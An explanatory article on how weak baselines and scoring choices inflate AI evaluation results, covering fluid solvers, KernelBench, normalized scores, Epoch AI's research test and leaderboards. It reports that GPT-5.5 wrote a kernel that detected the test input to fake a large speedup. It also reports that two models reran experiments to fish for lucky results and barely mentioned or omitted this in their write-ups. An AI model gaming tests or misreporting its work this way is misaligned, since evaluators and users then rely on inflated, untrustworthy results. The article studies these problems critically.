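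## Comparing an AI system with other programs

Another program is often a more convenient baseline than a person. An evaluator can run it thousands of times on the same inputs, without the risk that a human participant secretly uses AI. Evaluators usually choose a program because it is the standard tool for the job or because earlier papers used it, but it may not be the best one available, and it may not be set up well.

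In this invented example, a new AI program finishes a calculation in 40 seconds. Its speedup is the older program's time divided by its own, so a speedup below 1 means the new program is slower. Each row corrects one more weakness in the baseline.

| How the evaluator runs the older program | Time | New program's speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, on a slower processor | 200 s | 5 |
| Default settings, on the same processor | 100 s | 2.5 |
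| Tuned settings | 50 s | 1.25 |
| Tuned settings, at the new program's lower accuracy | 25 s | 0.63 |
| The latest version, otherwise the same | 20 s | 0.5 |

The new program is five times as fast as the baseline in the first row and half as fast as the baseline in the last.

### Solvers for fluid equations

Engineers calculate how air and water move by solving partial differential equations. A standard solver divides space into a grid and time into steps, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers typically train a machine-learning solver on a standard solver's results, aiming to produce similar ones faster.

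McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They found 82, of which 76 claimed machine learning did better and four claimed it did worse. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one and two were doubtful. The papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

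"Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related ..." sets two rules for a fair comparison between a machine-learning solver and a standard one. The standard solver must be efficient, and the two must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. Many papers broke the second rule by comparing their solver with the highly accurate one that had produced their training data. Suppose that standard solver takes 100 seconds on a 512 × 512 grid, and the machine-learning solver takes 1 second but is less accurate. The machine-learning solver then appears to be 100 times as fast. But a 64 × 64 grid has 64 times fewer cells and needs about 8 times fewer time steps, so the standard solver runs about 512 times as fast on it and finishes in about 0.2 seconds. If its accuracy on that grid matches the machine-learning solver's, the standard solver is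 about five times as fast as the machine-learning one.

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons in ten papers with stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original, and in seven it beat the machine-learning solver. They mainly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. These solvers are also several years old, and the results don't show how newer ones would compare.

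Some of the weak baselines were easy to avoid. In one paper, the baseline for a one-dimensional problem was a program written for two dimensions. Three papers reported a comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and a comparison with a stronger one later in the text.

### AI-written GPU code

A similar problem affected claims that language models can speed up AI software. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs calculations on a graphics chip. KernelBench is a set of 250 problems that test whether models can write kernels that run faster than PyTorch, a software library many AI researchers use.

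NVIDIA's recent chips have a mode called TF32, which multiplies matrices much faster by rounding numbers slightly more. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's baseline left it off. A model could therefore get a large speedup just by using TF32 in its own kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned it on for the baseline and added stricter tests of correctness. The average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88. None of the seven models tested reached 1 at any of the three levels of difficulty.

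The stricter tests were necessary because the original inputs were all positive. One problem asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the test input by its size and returned the input unchanged, for a "speedup" of 374. The average is a geometric mean, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast average out to 1. Even so, a single speedup of 374 raises the average of 100 problems by about 6%.

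The effects of the baseline and the tests varied with the type of problem. For problems with one operation, the stricter tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and turning on TF32 lowered it to 0.90. For problems that combine several operations, TF32 alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it further to 0.85.

The kernels can be useful even with an average below 1. GPT-5.5's best correct kernel beat PyTorch on 52% of the problems with one operation and 65% of those with several, so a programmer who tried both and kept the faster one would benefit. The models couldn't test and revise their kernels, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The original baseline is still the right one for users who need full precision, because TF32 is slightly less accurate.

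*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write kernels, reports two other faults in KernelBench. A kernel could pass without finishing its work, because its output could reuse memory that still held PyTorch's correct answer. Many test inputs were also so small that much of the measured time went into starting the kernels. Suppose each kernel takes 10 microseconds to start, PyTorch starts five and the model's code starts one, and the calculation takes 5 microseconds either way. The model's code is then 55/15 = 3.7 times as fast. If a larger input makes the calculation take 5,000 microseconds, the model's code is less than 1% faster.

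### Normalized scores

Evaluators often use two baselines to place a system on a scale:

normalized score = (system − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor might be random guessing or an existing method, and the ceiling might be an expert or the best known program. A system scores 0% if it matches the floor and 100% if it matches the ceiling. Here is how an improvement from 55 to 65 points looks on five such scales.

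| Floor | Ceiling | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 55% | 65% | 10 |
| 25 | 100 | 40% | 53% | 13 |
| 50 | 100 | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| 25 | 75 | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 70 | 25% | 75% | 50 |

The system's score has tripled if the floor is 50, but has risen by less than a fifth if the floor is 0. The ceiling doesn't affect the ratio between the old and new scores, because both are divided by the same number.

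Moving a task's floor or ceiling can change which of two systems ranks higher when evaluators average scores across several tasks, though not on a single task. Suppose system A leads by 10 points on one task and system B leads by 6 on another, both scored from 0 to 100. A leads the average by 2 points. If the evaluator raises the second task's floor to 50, B's lead on that task doubles to 12, and B leads the average by 1 point.

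The choice of scale can also change how fast progress seems to be. *TasteVal* rates AI systems by their normalized scores and by a compute multiplier, which is the computing power an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing power the system needs. The normalized scores of leading models double every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Their compute multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

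The two measures can differ this much if extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 10 hours of computing, 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores 90 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that scores 100 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model's score is only 11% higher, but its multiplier is twice as high.

### Epoch AI's test of automated research

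Epoch AI tested whether AI can do AI research by asking models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The ceiling was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and no internet access.

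GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, counting only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task and comparing the methods at similar training times. On a generous reading it achieved 35%, but it also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky result that would make a useless method look better. Claude Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned these reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have put an inflated score into the formula.

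The percentages depend on which methods Epoch chose as the floor and ceiling. Suppose, with invented scores, that the existing method (the floor) scores 50, SDPO (the ceiling) scores 60 and Sol's method scores 51.5. Sol then gets 15%, because its method covers 1.5 of the 10 points between them. If Epoch had instead chosen a human method that scores 53 as the ceiling, Sol would get 50%. If the ceiling stayed at 60 but the existing method scored only 45, Sol would get 43%.

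SDPO is a good comparator for testing whether a model can carry out a research project, from the first idea to a working method, as well as people once did. But it is a single project, and it succeeded well enough for Epoch to select it. Many human projects fail, so a typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of 100%. The test doesn't include such a team, so it can't show whether the models are worse than ordinary researchers. It also doesn't measure how much the models could help a researcher who supplies the ideas.

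Epoch tried to separate having an idea from carrying it out. It gave Claude Fable 5 the SDPO paper and also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, that had apparently memorized details of the paper. None of the three matched the paper's result, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

A score is also limited to what the evaluators know how to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* raises this objection to benchmarks of AI research in general, which cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. In Epoch's test, the score alone wouldn't have shown that Sol's improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

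### Win rates against a reference model

For tasks such as writing an email, there may be no score to normalize. Evaluators can instead count how often a judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. AlpacaEval does this with GPT-4-Turbo as the reference and a language model as the judge.

The choice of reference wouldn't matter if every model had a single strength that determined its chances against all others. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking players, assumes this:

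probability that A beats B = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A stronger model then has a higher win rate against any reference.

Real models are good at different tasks. Suppose three models answer equal numbers of questions about coding, law and poetry, and the judge always prefers the better answer.

| Quality of answers | Coding | Law | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
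| Model B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a judge compares three AI systems, A, B and C, on coding, law and poetry, with equal weight for each subject. B beats A on law and poetry, C beats B on coding and poetry, and A beats C on coding and law. Preferences that form a circle like this are called non-transitive, and they can arise even when the judge's choices are consistent on every question. With A as the reference, B wins 67% of its comparisons and C wins 33%, so B ranks first and C last. With B as the reference, C ranks first and A last, and with C as the reference, A ranks first and B last.

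Judges also contradict themselves. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave two language-model judges sets of three answers to the same instruction, each from a different model. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and for 8% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, it was 21% to 23%. This was partly because judges are influenced by which answer they see first. Both judges are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

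When Xu and colleagues compared 20 whole models, showing each pair of answers in both orders, they found no circles. But the rankings still changed with the reference, for example between Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus. This can happen without a circle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. A beats both of the others, but B ranks above A when C is the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first two win rates would imply that A beats C 69% of the time.

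Their solution is to compare every model with every other and calculate strengths from all the results. This raised the rankings' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose mostly comparing a new model with others of similar strength, which takes 5 comparisons instead of 19 in a leaderboard of 20 models.

With this solution, the whole pool of models becomes the comparator, so the ranking can change when the pool does. In the example with coding, law and poetry, all three models tie. If someone adds a copy of B, C moves into first place, because C gets another opponent it usually beats and A gets another it usually loses to.

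*ELSPR* (2025) notes that rewording the judge's instructions had done little to make its preferences more consistent. It proposes removing non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges. This could make a judge more consistent on each question, but it wouldn't remove circles that arise because models are good at different things.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

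Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. (Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.)

To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

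The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If those margins come from 95% confidence intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. That part of the advantage is luck and would disappear if Arena rescored the chosen version using only new votes. The rest comes from real differences between versions and would remain. But the version that Arena's voters like best may not be the best one for other purposes.

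Singh and colleagues also estimated the advantage by simulation but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, the organization behind the leaderboard, rejected the claim of 100 points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said that the numbers in the original plot were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation.

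According to The Decoder, LMArena also denied that testing many versions automatically gives a company an advantage, and said it tried to meet every testing request. It was considering some of the recommendations, including a fairer way to choose which models users see. LMArena's main defense was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

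Companies with many models on the leaderboard also collect more of its users' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with either no data from Arena or 70% of the data from Arena. With the Arena data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. A higher rank gained this way would mostly show that a model had been trained for this comparison.

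Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

### How to expose a bad baseline

The simplest check is to rerun the baseline. This shows whether it still achieves its published result, and several runs show how much the result varies by chance. If ten runs of the old program score between 60 and 68, a new program that scores 66 once hasn't clearly beaten it. Singh and colleagues tested the scoring method in the same way by entering the same program twice under different names.

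The baseline should also get as much tuning as the new program. Suppose the two programs are equally good, and each one's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who keeps the best of 50 settings for the new program but tries only the default for the baseline will find a lead of about 4.5 points on average. Trying 50 settings for each removes this advantage. Scoring the chosen settings on new data also removes any gain due to luck.

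Matching the budget means counting all the computing time, including time spent before the test. McGreivy and Hakim point out that speed comparisons between solvers leave out the time spent producing training data and training the model. If a machine-learning solver takes 1 second instead of 10 but needs 100 hours of preparation, it has to run 40,000 times to make up for that preparation. An engineer who needs only 500 simulations should use the standard solver.

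A second baseline shows whether the result depends on the first. For win rates, that means repeating the comparison with another reference model. For speed, it could mean testing against both the software most people use and the fastest available. If a kernel is 1.4 times as fast as PyTorch with TF32 off but 0.9 times as fast as PyTorch with TF32 on, it is an improvement only for people who can't turn TF32 on.
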